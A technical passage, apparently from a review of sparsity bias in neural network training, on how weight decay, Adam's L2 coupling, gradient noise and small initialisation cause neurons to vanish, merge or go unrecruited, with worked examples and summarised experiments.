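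A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v adds v·ReLU(w·x + b) to the output. Multiplying w and b by a positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves its contribution unchanged. If the penalty leaves out the bias, the smallest penalty for this contribution is λ·|v|·‖w‖ by the argument above, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) restate this with every ‖w‖ fixed at 1, so that the squared penalty on both layers becomes λ times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. Lasso uses the same kind of penalty to set coefficients to zero.

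Adding a neuron with ‖w‖ = 1 and a small outgoing weight t reduces the error on the data by at most about c·|t|, where c depends on the neuron's direction and bias, and adds λ·|t| to the weight penalty. Adding a small neuron therefore lowers the total loss only if c is greater than λ for some neuron. As a result, a network trained with weight decay can be at a minimum without some of its neurons even though it doesn't fit the data perfectly.

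GELU doesn't allow this exact rescaling, but GELU(z) is close to z/2 near zero, so a similar threshold determines whether a vanishing GELU neuron is at a saddle or a minimum.

Savarese and colleagues point out that, for N training examples, at least one of the best solutions has no more than N + 1 neurons, however wide the network is, but other solutions may be equally good. With a single input and no penalty on the biases, the weight penalty for a function is usually the total amount by which its slope changes. Joining the data points with straight lines gives the lowest penalty, but where the slope has to rise, it can often rise gradually without increasing the penalty. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 neurons, which both reached the lowest penalty but computed different functions.

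Ongie and Soudry (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the cost formula to several inputs. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, proved that finite-width networks solve a broader class of fitting problems, posed over a much larger space of functions with penalties related to weight decay. These results show that a finite network is enough, but not that every best solution is small.

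### Few distinct neurons, not few neurons

A ReLU neuron can be split into copies without changing the weight decay penalty. If we replace it with two copies and divide all their weights by √2, each copy contributes half of the original output, and the sum of the squared weights stays the same. The penalty is also unchanged with a hundred copies whose weights are a tenth of the original size. Weight decay can therefore lead to a layer in which all 100 neurons are active but the effective width is one. It does discourage copies that partly cancel each other. If one copy contributes 1.5 times the original output and another contributes −0.5 times, the penalty doubles.

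Whether the penalty includes the biases affects how many distinct neurons the best solution has. On inputs from 0 to 1, the neurons ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(x + 3), each with an outgoing weight of 1, add up to the single neuron ReLU(3x + 6). If the penalty excludes the biases, it is 3λ for either the three neurons or the single one. If it includes them, merging the three neurons lowers the penalty slightly, from (√2 + √5 + √10)λ, or about 6.81λ, to √45·λ, or about 6.71λ.

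Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, studied networks with one input, one hidden ReLU layer and an unpenalised straight line added to the output. Including the biases in the penalty multiplies the penalty for a kink, or change of slope, at position x by √(1 + x²). They prove that exactly one function then fits the data perfectly with the smallest penalty, and that it has fewer kinks than there are data points. It also has the fewest kinks of any perfect fit, provided the data never curve the same way over six or more consecutive points. They give a counterexample with a longer curved stretch. For classification into two classes, the result needs no such condition.

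They also trained networks of 200 neurons on a small data set with λ = 0.001. When the penalty included the biases, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest possible for those data. Without the biases in the penalty, the kinks were scattered and part of the function was almost smooth. With small initial weights, both versions gave sparse solutions. Boursier and Flammarion note that many neurons may remain nonzero even in a sparse solution, but they line up in a few directions.

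These theorems describe the best possible solution but don't show that training finds it. The exact results on kinks also don't extend to networks with several inputs.

### Filters lost in image networks

Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, provide the most detailed measurements of neurons lost to regularization. Their main network, BasicNet, uses ReLU and batch normalization, and has seven convolutional layers with 1,856 filters in total, followed by two fully connected layers. They count a filter as inactive if its output never exceeds 10⁻¹² on the whole training set. They also make a separate count of filters whose batch normalization scale γ is below 0.001 in absolute value, and the two counts are usually nearly the same. Setting the inactive filters to zero didn't change the test error.

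The table gives some of their results, averaged over three runs.

| Optimizer and regularization | CIFAR-10: inactive filters | CIFAR-10: test error | CIFAR-100: inactive filters | CIFAR-100: test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD, none | 0% | 11.3% | 0% | 40.1% |
| SGD, L2 of 0.00001 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% | 39.0% |
| SGD, L2 of 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| SGD, L2 of 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% | 23% | 47.1% |
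| Adam, none | 3% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.00001 | 48% | 10.7% | 5% | 40.6% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.0001 | 71% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam, weight decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| Adam, weight decay of 0.0005 | 81% | 18.1% | 59% | 43.3% |

Almost no filters became inactive without regularization. Adam and SGD reached the same best error on CIFAR-10, 10.5%, but at that error Adam left 71% of the filters inactive and SGD left none. SGD made filters inactive only when the regularization was strong enough to reduce accuracy.

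ReLU's zero slope for negative inputs was only part of the reason the filters died. When Mehta and colleagues replaced ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, the share of filters lost on CIFAR-100 fell only from 47% to 41%. Reducing the learning rate of γ to a tenth was more effective, lowering the share to 33%. It also improved the test error from 36.6% to 35.0%, so some of the filters lost at the original rate may have been useful.

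Narrower versions of BasicNet lost a smaller share of their filters. On CIFAR-10, networks with 1,856, 960 and 480 filters lost 70%, 51% and 23% of them, leaving about 560, 470 and 370. These final counts are much closer together than the original ones, as one would expect if the task partly determines how many filters remain. But the wider networks still kept more filters, as in Dufort-Labbé and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18. The wider BasicNets also had lower test errors.

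### Why rarely active filters disappear

Mehta and colleagues' main explanation is that regularization removes selective filters, which respond to few images. A filter receives a gradient from the data only when it fires, but the regularizer shrinks its weights at every step. The rare-input calculation above gives the same prediction even without random batches, because averaging over all examples makes the benefit of a rarely useful neuron small but doesn't reduce the penalty on its weights.

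The filters in BasicNet's sixth convolutional layer were more selective under Adam than under SGD. With weak regularization, Adam gave them positive scales γ and negative offsets β, so they fired on at most about half of their inputs. SGD gave some filters positive offsets. When Mehta and colleagues strengthened the regularization under Adam, about two thirds of the layer's filters became inactive. They don't explain why Adam makes filters more selective.

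Training with larger batches also removed fewer filters, as expected. If a filter fires on one image in a thousand, about 4% of batches of 40 images contain such an image, compared with about 15% of batches of 160. With larger batches, the filter therefore shrinks for fewer steps between gradients. On CIFAR-100, with Adam and L2 of 0.0001, the share of filters lost fell from 57% with batches of 20 to 29% with batches of 160, over the same number of steps. But smaller batches also have noisier gradients, which may remove neurons in other ways.

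Starting every offset β at 1 increased the share of filters lost on CIFAR-100 from 46% to 53%. This doesn't fit the explanation well, because the change makes filters fire more often at first, which should protect them.

Harder tasks seem to preserve more filters. Mehta and colleagues tested this with two sets of about 50,000 computer-generated images of objects from 30 classes. The sets differed only in their backgrounds. BasicNet lost 70% of its filters with plain backgrounds and 57% with cluttered ones. This comparison is cleaner than the one between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which also differ in their number of classes.

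On ImageNet, BasicNet lost at most 0.2% of its filters, but Mehta and colleagues used larger batches and a learning rate ten times smaller there, and both changes should reduce the loss of filters. VGG-16, a larger image network, still lost about 7% of its convolutional filters on ImageNet (292 of 4,224), compared with 71% on TinyImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes.

### L2 regularization and weight decay under Adam

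With L2 regularization, Adam rescales a gradient that includes the penalty's contribution, λ times the weight. Suppose a weight of 1 gets no gradient from the data, λ is 0.0001 and the learning rate is 0.001. The penalty's gradient is only 0.0001, but Adam divides it by a running average of about the same size, so the weight falls by about 0.001 per step and is near zero after roughly 1,000 steps. Weight decay that removes 0.01% of the weight at each step leaves about 90% of it after 1,000 steps.

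The difference is reversed for weights with large gradients. If the typical gradient is 0.01, L2 regularization shrinks a weight of 1 by only about 0.00001 per step, a hundredth of what it takes off the weight with no gradient from the data. Under Adam, L2 therefore has the strongest effect on the weights that the data affect least. This fits the CIFAR-100 results, where L2 of 0.0001 removed 47% of the filters and weight decay of 0.0001 removed 3%, at nearly the same test error. Under SGD, the two methods gave almost identical results.

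A comparison of optimizers in Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2019), *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks*, supports this account. RMSProp, which also divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, removed about as many filters as Adam. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, divides by the largest value that average has reached, so a weight's updates don't suddenly grow when its gradient becomes small. On CIFAR-100 with an L2 penalty of 0.0001, 13% of filters trained with AMSGrad had a scale γ near zero, compared with 47% for Adam.

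The coupling between L2 and Adam can't be the whole cause, because networks trained with Adam also lost filters with weight decay. At a decay of 0.0005 per step on CIFAR-10, they lost 81% of their filters, while those trained with SGD lost 8%. Greater selectivity could explain this gap, but so could step size. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, 0.001 here, so its gradient updates may counteract the decay less than SGD's do.

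Adam with separate weight decay is called AdamW and is commonly used to train language models. The CIFAR-100 result at 0.0001 shows that AdamW doesn't necessarily remove many neurons. Mehta and colleagues tested only convolutional image networks, and their work predates Muon, an optimizer that makes the update to a weight matrix about equally strong in all directions. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to current language models.

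### Symmetry and weight decay

The product penalty is an example of a more general result. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) extends Chen and colleagues' mirror argument to any reflection of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged, and adds the effect of weight decay. Moving a point straight onto the mirror reduces the sum of its squared weights by the square of the distance moved. The loss on the data has no slope across the mirror, so near the mirror it also changes only in proportion to the squared distance. A finite amount of weight decay can therefore outweigh the improvement in fit from leaving the mirror.

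Ziyin proves that, for any parameter values that are not on the mirror, strong enough weight decay gives the nearest point on the mirror a lower total loss. If the downward curvature of the loss is bounded, strong enough decay also puts every minimum on the mirror. The theorem doesn't show that the usual amounts of decay are strong enough.

Weight decay favours a vanished neuron when the mirror symmetry comes from reversing the signs of all a neuron's weights, as with tanh, and two identical neurons when it comes from swapping two neurons. For example, if corresponding weights in the two neurons are 1 and 3, setting both to their average, 2, lowers the sum of squares from 10 to 8. Identical neurons need not vanish. With the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², any positive weight decay makes the two weights equal at the minimum, but no finite amount makes them zero.

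Ziyin looked for this effect by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum. With a weight decay of 0.001, the 128 neurons of a fully connected layer formed blocks of neurons whose activity on test images was strongly correlated. Such blocks were rare without weight decay. This is consistent with neurons becoming duplicates, but strong correlation doesn't prove it, since two different neurons can also be correlated if they respond to the same class of image.

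In another experiment, Ziyin deliberately added a symmetry to ResNet-18 by replacing every weight with the product of two weights, then trained it with ordinary weight decay. Accuracy stayed at about 93%, but the weights became very sparse, and setting those below 10⁻⁶ to zero had no noticeable effect. This is good evidence that the product form allows a squared penalty to produce zeros, although it concerns individual weights rather than whole neurons.

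### Removing the symmetry

If symmetry causes the loss of neurons, removing it should prevent that loss. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) removes the symmetry by adding a small random number, fixed throughout training, to each weight before the network uses it. The penalty applies only to the part of the weight that training adjusts, so the effect is the same as weight decay towards a random point instead of zero.

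In the one-neuron example with s = 0.3 and λ = 0.4, suppose the penalty pulls the weights towards 0.01 and 0.02. The origin is no longer stationary, because the penalty now has a gradient there. The new minimum is at about 0.055 and 0.061. The neuron hasn't vanished, but its slope is only about 0.003, compared with a target of 0.3. Removing the symmetry can therefore keep a neuron from vanishing without making it useful.

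This affects how to read the experiments, several of which measure rank by counting the directions in which a layer's activity varies by more than a tiny threshold. Ziyin and colleagues trained four-layer networks on MNIST digits. With strong weight decay, ordinarily trained networks had low rank and poor accuracy, while networks with random offsets had higher rank and much better accuracy. The offsets themselves can raise the measured rank, so the gain in accuracy is the more convincing result.

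In another test, some hidden neurons in a two-layer ReLU network started out identical. With both SGD and Adam, these duplicates stayed identical, and the training loss depended on how many there were. With the offsets, the initial number of duplicates no longer affected the final loss.

The method also helped in self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training left 70% of the directions in the network's last layer almost unused, and a simple classifier based on that layer reached 22.2% accuracy. With offsets in the last two layers, no directions were unused and accuracy rose to about 32%. With ordinary training, a classifier based on the layers before those two reached 46.8%, so lost capacity accounted for only about 40% of the gap between 22.2% and 46.8%.

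At normal levels of weight decay, ResNet-18 reached about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with small offsets as without them. This suggests that any capacity the network lost to the symmetries didn't noticeably limit its accuracy.

When a network learns a series of tasks, the effect of weight decay may depend on its strength. Ziyin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on ten versions of MNIST, nine of them scrambled, with a weight decay of 0.01. Rank and accuracy fell from task to task with ordinary training, but the offsets largely prevented this. Dohare and colleagues had found that L2 regularization helped networks keep learning on a much longer series of scrambled MNIST tasks. The two results are compatible if moderate regularization keeps weights from growing too large, while stronger regularization also removes neurons that later tasks need. Neither experiment varied the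 strength in a way that tests this.

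## How gradient noise shrinks and merges neurons

Gradient noise can remove weak neurons, as weight decay does, but without penalizing their weights, and even where the full gradient would make the neurons grow. Chen and colleagues call this stochastic collapse. It depends on the invariant sets described earlier, where a neuron has vanished or two neurons are identical. The noise that could push the weights off such a set is zero on the set and grows roughly in proportion to the distance from it.

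### Noise proportional to the weight

Suppose each training step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the weight grows by 5% per step on average. But one step of each kind, taken together, multiplies the weight by 0.9. After 100 steps, the average weight over many runs is about 130 times the starting value, while the median is about 0.5% of the starting value. A few runs that grow enormously account for the high average. Only about 14% of runs end above their starting value, and this share approaches zero as training continues.

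The continuous version of this process is geometric Brownian motion:

dθ = μθ·dt + ζθ·dB

Here θ is the weight, μ is its growth rate, ζ is the strength of the noise, and dB is a small random change with mean zero and variance dt. The logarithm of θ changes at an average rate of μ − ζ²/2. The −ζ²/2 term arises because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value. If μ is less than ζ²/2, the logarithm drifts towards minus infinity and θ tends to zero.

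Chen and colleagues show that training with a single weight behaves like this near an invariant set at zero, and that the set attracts training if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L is the training loss and D is half the variance of the gradient noise per unit of training time. If the sum is negative, the set doesn't attract training. At a maximum of the loss, L″(0) is negative, but strong enough noise can still make the sum positive. The same applies to a saddle in the directions where the loss falls. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so higher learning rates and smaller batches should both strengthen the attraction.

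In the one-neuron example with equal weights, zero changes from repelling the weights to attracting them as the noise increases. If both weights equal θ, each follows the slope of the loss ¼(θ² − s)². For s = 1.5, this loss has minima at about ±1.22 and a maximum at zero, where L″(0) = −1.5. Noise of strength ζθ gives D″(0) = ζ², so zero attracts the weights once ζ exceeds √3, or about 1.73. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the weights settled near the minima at ζ = 0.1, spread out towards zero at ζ = 1, and collapsed to zero at ζ = 2.5. Simulations at more closely spaced noise levels, with 10,000 runs at each, showed a sudden transition where the formula predicts it.

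### A neuron with noisy labels

Gradient noise in a real network depends on the data and the current weights in complicated ways, so Chen and colleagues analyse label noise, which comes from adding a new random number to each target value at every step.

In the one-neuron example, the network's output is negligible near the origin, so a step with label noise ξ adds η(s + ξ)·w₂ to w₁ and η(s + ξ)·w₁ to w₂, where η is the learning rate. The step therefore multiplies the sum w₁ + w₂ by 1 + η(s + ξ). If s = 0.3, η = 0.1, and ξ is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the sum is multiplied by 1.23 or 0.83, so it typically grows by about 1% per step. If ξ is ±3 instead, the factors are 1.33 and 0.73, and the sum typically shrinks by about 1.5% per step. The difference w₁ − w₂ shrinks in both cases. The neuron therefore vanishes under the stronger noise, even though the average update enlarges the sum by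 3%.

For a neuron f(x) = w₂·σ(w₁·x), with σ smooth, σ(0) = 0 and σ′(0) positive, the general condition is

σ′(0) · ηζ²/2 > |Σxy| / Σx²

where the sums run over the training examples and ζ is now the standard deviation of the label noise. The right-hand side is the steepness of the best straight line through the origin, which Chen and colleagues call the signal. In the example, the signal is 0.3 and σ′(0) is 1, so the neuron vanishes if ζ is above about 2.45. GELU has a slope of ½ at zero, so ηζ² would have to be twice as large.

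The formula scales the noise for steps that use one example each. With b examples per batch and independent noise on each label, the noise partly averages out, so the left-hand side must be divided by b. At a learning rate of 0.1, even noise with ζ = 0.5 can remove only neurons with a signal below 0.0125. Label noise of ordinary strength therefore mainly affects neurons that contribute little.

Chen and colleagues checked the condition on 32 data points and again found a sudden transition at the predicted noise level. They initialized the weights with a standard deviation of only 0.001, so this experiment tests whether noise holds a tiny neuron near zero, not whether it can shrink a large one.

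### From one weight to many

For several weights, Chen and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition for attraction. Noise may push the weights towards the set along some directions and away from it along others, and their theorem doesn't settle every such case. Their definition of attraction is also local. It means that a run starting close enough to the set will very probably stay close, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the set from ordinary starting weights.

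Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, find that noise of equal strength in every direction across the set can trap the weights by itself only if there is one such direction. Noise along the line to the set lowers the average logarithm of the distance at a rate of ζ²/2, as before, but each sideways direction raises it at the same rate, because a sideways step always leads further away. With two directions across the set, the effects cancel, and with three or more, the noise drives the weights away.

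A neuron with 100 inputs, a bias and one outgoing weight collapses only if all 102 of its weights reach zero. Collapse is still possible because real gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. In the one-neuron example, noise can remove the neuron because the same random number ξ moves both weights. A larger neuron collapses only if the noise is concentrated in suitable directions or if the gradient or weight decay contributes.

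More noise doesn't always strengthen the attraction. In a network with two neurons, Chen and colleagues found that label noise made the neurons identical. Higher learning rates and noise levels sped this up, but above a threshold the neurons stopped merging.

The continuous equation has no such limit in one dimension, but discrete steps can produce one. If ξ is ±15 in the one-neuron example, each step multiplies w₁ + w₂ by 2.53 or −0.47, and the size of the sum typically grows by about 9% per step. Noise therefore removes this neuron only at strengths between about 2.5 and 14. Something similar may happen with the two neurons.

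### Merged neurons in image networks

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, both with GELU in place of ReLU. They compared the weights of every pair of neurons in a layer using the measure

2‖a − b‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

where a and b are the two neurons' weight vectors. The result is 0 for identical neurons and 2 for neurons whose weights point in unrelated directions.

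In some layers, nearly all pairs stayed close to 2. In others, a peak formed near 0 during training, and the layer ended up with several large clusters of nearly identical neurons. Sorting the neurons by their incoming weights revealed the same clusters in their outgoing weights. The VGG-16 network had trained for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and the ResNet-18 network for a million steps at 0.02.

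For these clusters, the appendix gives a cut-off of 0.1 on the measure above for treating neurons as nearly identical. Because that measure squares the distance, two neurons of equal length could differ by up to 32% of that length and still count as one. The 10% rule for counting independent neurons is much stricter if it refers to the unsquared distance.

Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps. In VGG-16, the share of neurons that were independent fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of filters doubles from 256 to 512. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that collapse counteracts excess width. In ResNet-18, the share rose and fell from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to connections that skip layers, because a neuron joined to another by such a connection can vanish only if both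 lose their incoming and outgoing weights.

Giving more of the training images a random wrong label, drawn afresh for each batch, also reduced the number of independent neurons.

### Batch size and weight decay

The theory predicts that halving the batch size will have about the same effect as doubling the learning rate, but this didn't hold in the image networks. Chen and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.02 and found no simple relationship between batch size and the number of independent neurons. They suggest this may be because the batches were drawn without replacement or because the images were randomly altered during training. Neither factor changes with the learning rate, so they could complicate the comparison across batch sizes and not the one across learning rates, but this is a conjecture.

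A more serious problem is that all these networks were trained with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0005, and weight decay can also make neurons vanish or merge. It even accounts for the matching clusters in the outgoing weights, since the penalty on two neurons with the same incoming weights is smallest when their outgoing weights are also equal.

Raising the learning rate strengthens weight decay as well as gradient noise. If the decay is applied in the usual way, with momentum of 0.9, a weight that gets no gradient from the data shrinks by about 0.05% per step at a learning rate of 0.1. After 10,000 steps, less than 1% of it is left, compared with about 60% at a learning rate of 0.01. A higher learning rate could therefore produce more vanished neurons within a fixed number of steps even if gradient noise had no effect.

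The label-noise experiment avoids this problem because the learning rate and the number of steps stayed the same. But wrong labels also weaken the average gradient, so weight decay can more easily outweigh a neuron's contribution. More noise and a weaker average gradient would both reduce the count.

The two causes are hard to separate even in theory. In the one-neuron example, label noise has the same average effect on the learned slope as L2 regularization of strength λ = ηζ²/2. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the average slope follows the L2 path throughout training. With a learning rate η of 0.1, label noise with a standard deviation ζ of 0.1 would match a λ of 0.0005.

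### Large steps without weight decay

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence for the effect of noise. Its main experiments use no weight decay. The paper starts from the fact that SGD on squared error is equivalent to full-batch gradient descent with random changes to the labels. The variance of these changes is proportional to the training loss, so the noise normally shrinks as the network fits its data.

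Large steps can sustain the gradient noise by preventing the loss from falling. In the one-neuron example with equal weights and a target slope of 2, a learning rate of 0.6 makes the learned slope alternate indefinitely between about 1.07 and 2.60. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the term "loss stabilization" for this behavior, in which the loss stays roughly level. Meanwhile, the noise continues to change the network in ways the loss curve doesn't show.

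Their simplest test used a diagonal linear network, which is a set of one-neuron examples, one for each input, whose outputs are added. It had 80 training examples and 200 inputs, of which only 20 affected the target. The longer the learning rate stayed high, the more of the unnecessary products w₁w₂ shrank towards zero, and the lower the final test loss was. Small steps didn't have this effect, and full-batch gradient descent with large steps didn't generally find the sparsest solution, so both noise and large steps were needed. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reviews earlier theory in which noise biases these networks towards sparser solutions, a bias that gradient flow lacks.

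Another test used a deeper ReLU network with ten neurons in each hidden layer, trained on 50 examples produced by a network with two per layer. All versions reached the same training loss, but those that spent longer at a high learning rate had sparser activity and lower test loss. This is evidence of a bias towards sparsity, because the denser solutions fitted the training data just as well.

However, sparsity in these ReLU networks doesn't necessarily mean that neurons are lost. Andriushchenko and colleagues measure the average share of a layer's neurons that are active on an input, counting neurons with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one, so their measure combines duplication with activation sparsity. The five-neuron layer from the start would score about 10%, although it needs two of its five neurons. In another experiment, a network with 100 ReLU neurons learned a curve from 12 points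 and became much simpler during the high-rate phase. It did so because neurons stopped activating on the data, even though their weights didn't become zero.

They also trained DenseNet-100, a deep image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. In its last block, the measure was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. On CIFAR-100, without momentum or altered images, test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with larger ones. But small steps left the early and middle layers of their image networks close to their random starting weights, so these networks had learned less from the data. That could explain both their denser activity and their higher error. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparser features cause the lower error.

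The proposed explanation for deep networks, also a conjecture, is that noise pushes the weights towards settings where small weight changes affect the outputs on fewer training examples. A ReLU neuron would then be active on as few examples as the task allows, though it can still be essential on those examples.

### Neurons that fail to separate

Noise can also preserve duplicates because the examples that would separate them are rare. In *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this for a network of two ReLU neurons without biases. The first task needs only one direction, so both neurons turn towards it. On the second task, the loss is lower when the neurons point in opposite directions.

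Only inputs that activate one neuron but not the other can drive the two apart. If the angle between the neurons is δ, such inputs make up a fraction δ/π of the total. Every other input changes both neurons in the same way, while weight decay shrinks the difference between them. The full gradient includes the rare inputs at every step, so gradient flow separates the neurons after a moderate delay. SGD uses only a sample of inputs at each step and may not draw one of the rare ones before weight decay merges the neurons.

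Suppose the batch size is 16, the learning rate is 0.001, the weight decay is 0.05, and the angle at the start of the second task is 0.00001 radians. By the paper's estimate, all later batches together would then contain only about one such input on average. In a simulation with these settings and long training on the first task, full-batch gradient descent separated the neurons, but four SGD runs from the same weights stayed at a loss of about 0.6, roughly the best a single neuron can achieve.

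The proof follows the actual SGD steps rather than the continuous approximation. But the attraction comes from weight decay, not from the logarithmic drift that Chen and colleagues describe. Without weight decay, the angle would shrink only in inverse proportion to the time spent on the first task, instead of exponentially. The guarantee also covers only a special set of starting weights, and random initialization falls in this set slightly more than 1% of the time.

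Ramachandran and Sra measured the attraction directly in a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on modular arithmetic with AdamW and compared pairs of neurons in its feed-forward layers. Their condition for trapping held at 50–62% of the checkpoints, and the average movement was towards merging at 63–74%. Sudden instabilities repeatedly interrupted the attraction. They also conclude that weight decay helps to drive merging under AdamW.

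Ramachandran and Sra claim more broadly that neurons merge in distinct steps, which appear as peaks in the variation between training runs. Their results in small networks, where they could follow individual units, support this. In one of these networks, changing the task made merged units separate again, which did not happen in Zhao and colleagues' two-neuron example. For larger networks, they use a measure of the weight matrices' rank, so the peaks there are not a direct count of merged neurons.

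### Why collapse might improve accuracy

Chen and colleagues argue that losing neurons need not make a network perform worse, because collapse mostly removes what the network would have learned from noise in its data. They study a two-layer network without activation functions (the student) that learns from the noisy outputs of a simpler network (the teacher). The relationship between inputs and outputs in the data can be split into independent patterns of different strengths. The strong patterns come mostly from the teacher, and the weak ones mostly from noise.

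Under these assumptions, the student learns each pattern separately, just as the neuron in the one-neuron example learns a slope. Label noise keeps the learned strength at zero for any pattern weaker than ηζ²/2. If ηζ² is 0.2, the student never learns patterns weaker than 0.1, and it learns a pattern of strength 1 with an average strength of about 0.9.

This also suggests why it can help to keep the learning rate high after the loss has stopped falling. While the learning rate is high, a pattern of strength 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. If the learning rate then drops to a tenth of its value, ηζ² falls to 0.02 and the pattern starts to grow at a rate of 0.08. After 100 units of time at the high learning rate, the pattern needs 125 units to return to its original size, and after 200 it needs 250. Stronger patterns recover sooner or never collapsed. If training stops before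 the weak patterns grow back, the student has learned most of the signal and little of the noise.

In simulations with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and a teacher with eight patterns, students trained with more label noise had lower test loss. Smaller batches also lowered test loss when Chen and colleagues replaced label noise with ordinary batch noise, so the predicted effect of batch size, which was missing from the image networks, appears in this simpler setting. The model assumes uncorrelated inputs, noise that acts on each pattern separately, and starting weights already aligned with the patterns, none of which is exactly true of real networks.

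In a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but networks that spent longer at the high rate reached higher accuracy after the rate dropped. They also had fewer independent neurons just before the drop.

Weight decay was active here too, and a longer phase at a high learning rate gives it more time to remove neurons. DenseNet-100 trained without weight decay also reached lower test error after longer high-rate phases, so the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on weight decay. Neither experiment changed the number of independent neurons while keeping the rest of training the same, so the merging could be a side effect of whatever improved accuracy.

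Collapse can also remove useful patterns. The threshold depends only on a pattern's strength, so a weak pattern that comes from the teacher disappears along with the noise. In the 12-point curve experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that even larger steps produced a network too simple to fit all the training points.

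## Small initial weights and the gradual recruitment of neurons

Neuron death, weight decay and gradient noise all remove neurons that were in use, but a network can also end up small because training never recruited the surplus neurons. If the initial weights are tiny, the network starts with almost no working neurons and adds them a few at a time until it fits the data. This still counts as sparsity bias, because training ends at a function that a smaller architecture could compute.

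### A strong slope and a weak one

In the one-neuron example, let p = w₁w₂ be the learned slope. Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to the other weight times (s − p), so p changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(s − p). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and this becomes

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

While p is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, and it then levels off at s. Starting from p₀, it reaches half its target at time

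t = ln(s/p₀ − 1) / (2s)

With p₀ = 10⁻⁶ (each weight starts at 0.001), this takes until about t = 7 for a slope of 1 and t = 58 for a slope of 0.1.

Now suppose a diagonal linear network has two such neurons, each with its own input, and must learn both slopes. At t = 30, the first slope is almost exactly 1 and the second is about 0.0004. The loss has fallen by 99% and has looked flat since about t = 10. If training stopped here, the second neuron would seem unused, but by t = 80 both neurons are in use.

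Some counting rules would even show the number of neurons falling. Chen and colleagues' rule compares the norm of each neuron's weights with the largest norm in the layer. At the start, both neurons have weights of 0.001, so the rule keeps both. At t = 7, the first neuron's weights are about 0.74 and the second's are about 0.002, so the rule removes the second neuron even though its weights have doubled. Telling recruitment from discarding requires following the weights over time or training for longer. A neuron that is still small near a saddle will eventually grow if it can reduce the loss, but a dead ReLU neuron on fixed inputs won't.

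The delay depends on the data as well as the initial weights. By the time the network has nearly learned the slope of 1, its learned value for a weaker slope s₂ has grown to only about p₀ to the power 1 − s₂. With p₀ = 10⁻⁶, that is 0.000004 for s₂ = 0.1 but 0.25 for s₂ = 0.9, so the network learns two slopes of similar size at almost the same time.

### How small ReLU neurons line up

In a ReLU network, the direction of a neuron's incoming weights determines which examples activate it. While all the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so the error on each example is about as large as its target y. With squared error, a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v then follows

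dw/dt = v·D and dv/dt = w·D

where D is the sum of y·x over the examples that activate the neuron, and x includes a constant 1 for the bias. D doesn't depend on the other neurons. If two neurons fire on the same examples and their outgoing weights have the same sign, they therefore turn towards the same direction. Smaller initial weights don't slow this turning, but they give the neurons more time to turn before their outputs affect the loss.

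Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, analyse networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinitely small steps and initial weights. They prove that the neurons first turn towards a few directions, which depend only on the training data, while the loss hardly changes. The neurons then grow, starting with those for which D is largest. For a given data set, training can lead to only finitely many functions, however wide the network is. If the data are K points on a line, each of these functions has at most 2K + 1 kinks. One could also reach each function by growing a network one tiny neuron at a time, training to convergence after each addition.

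In one experiment, they trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on five points whose targets alternated between 1 and 0. With small initial weights, the network usually joined the points with straight lines, but with larger ones it produced a much more irregular curve. In another experiment, they took the points from a W-shaped function, and the neurons' kinks gathered at the corners of the W. The complexity of the result depended on the function to be learned, not on the number of training points. They used full-batch gradient descent without explicit regularization, so neither gradient noise nor weight decay can explain these results.

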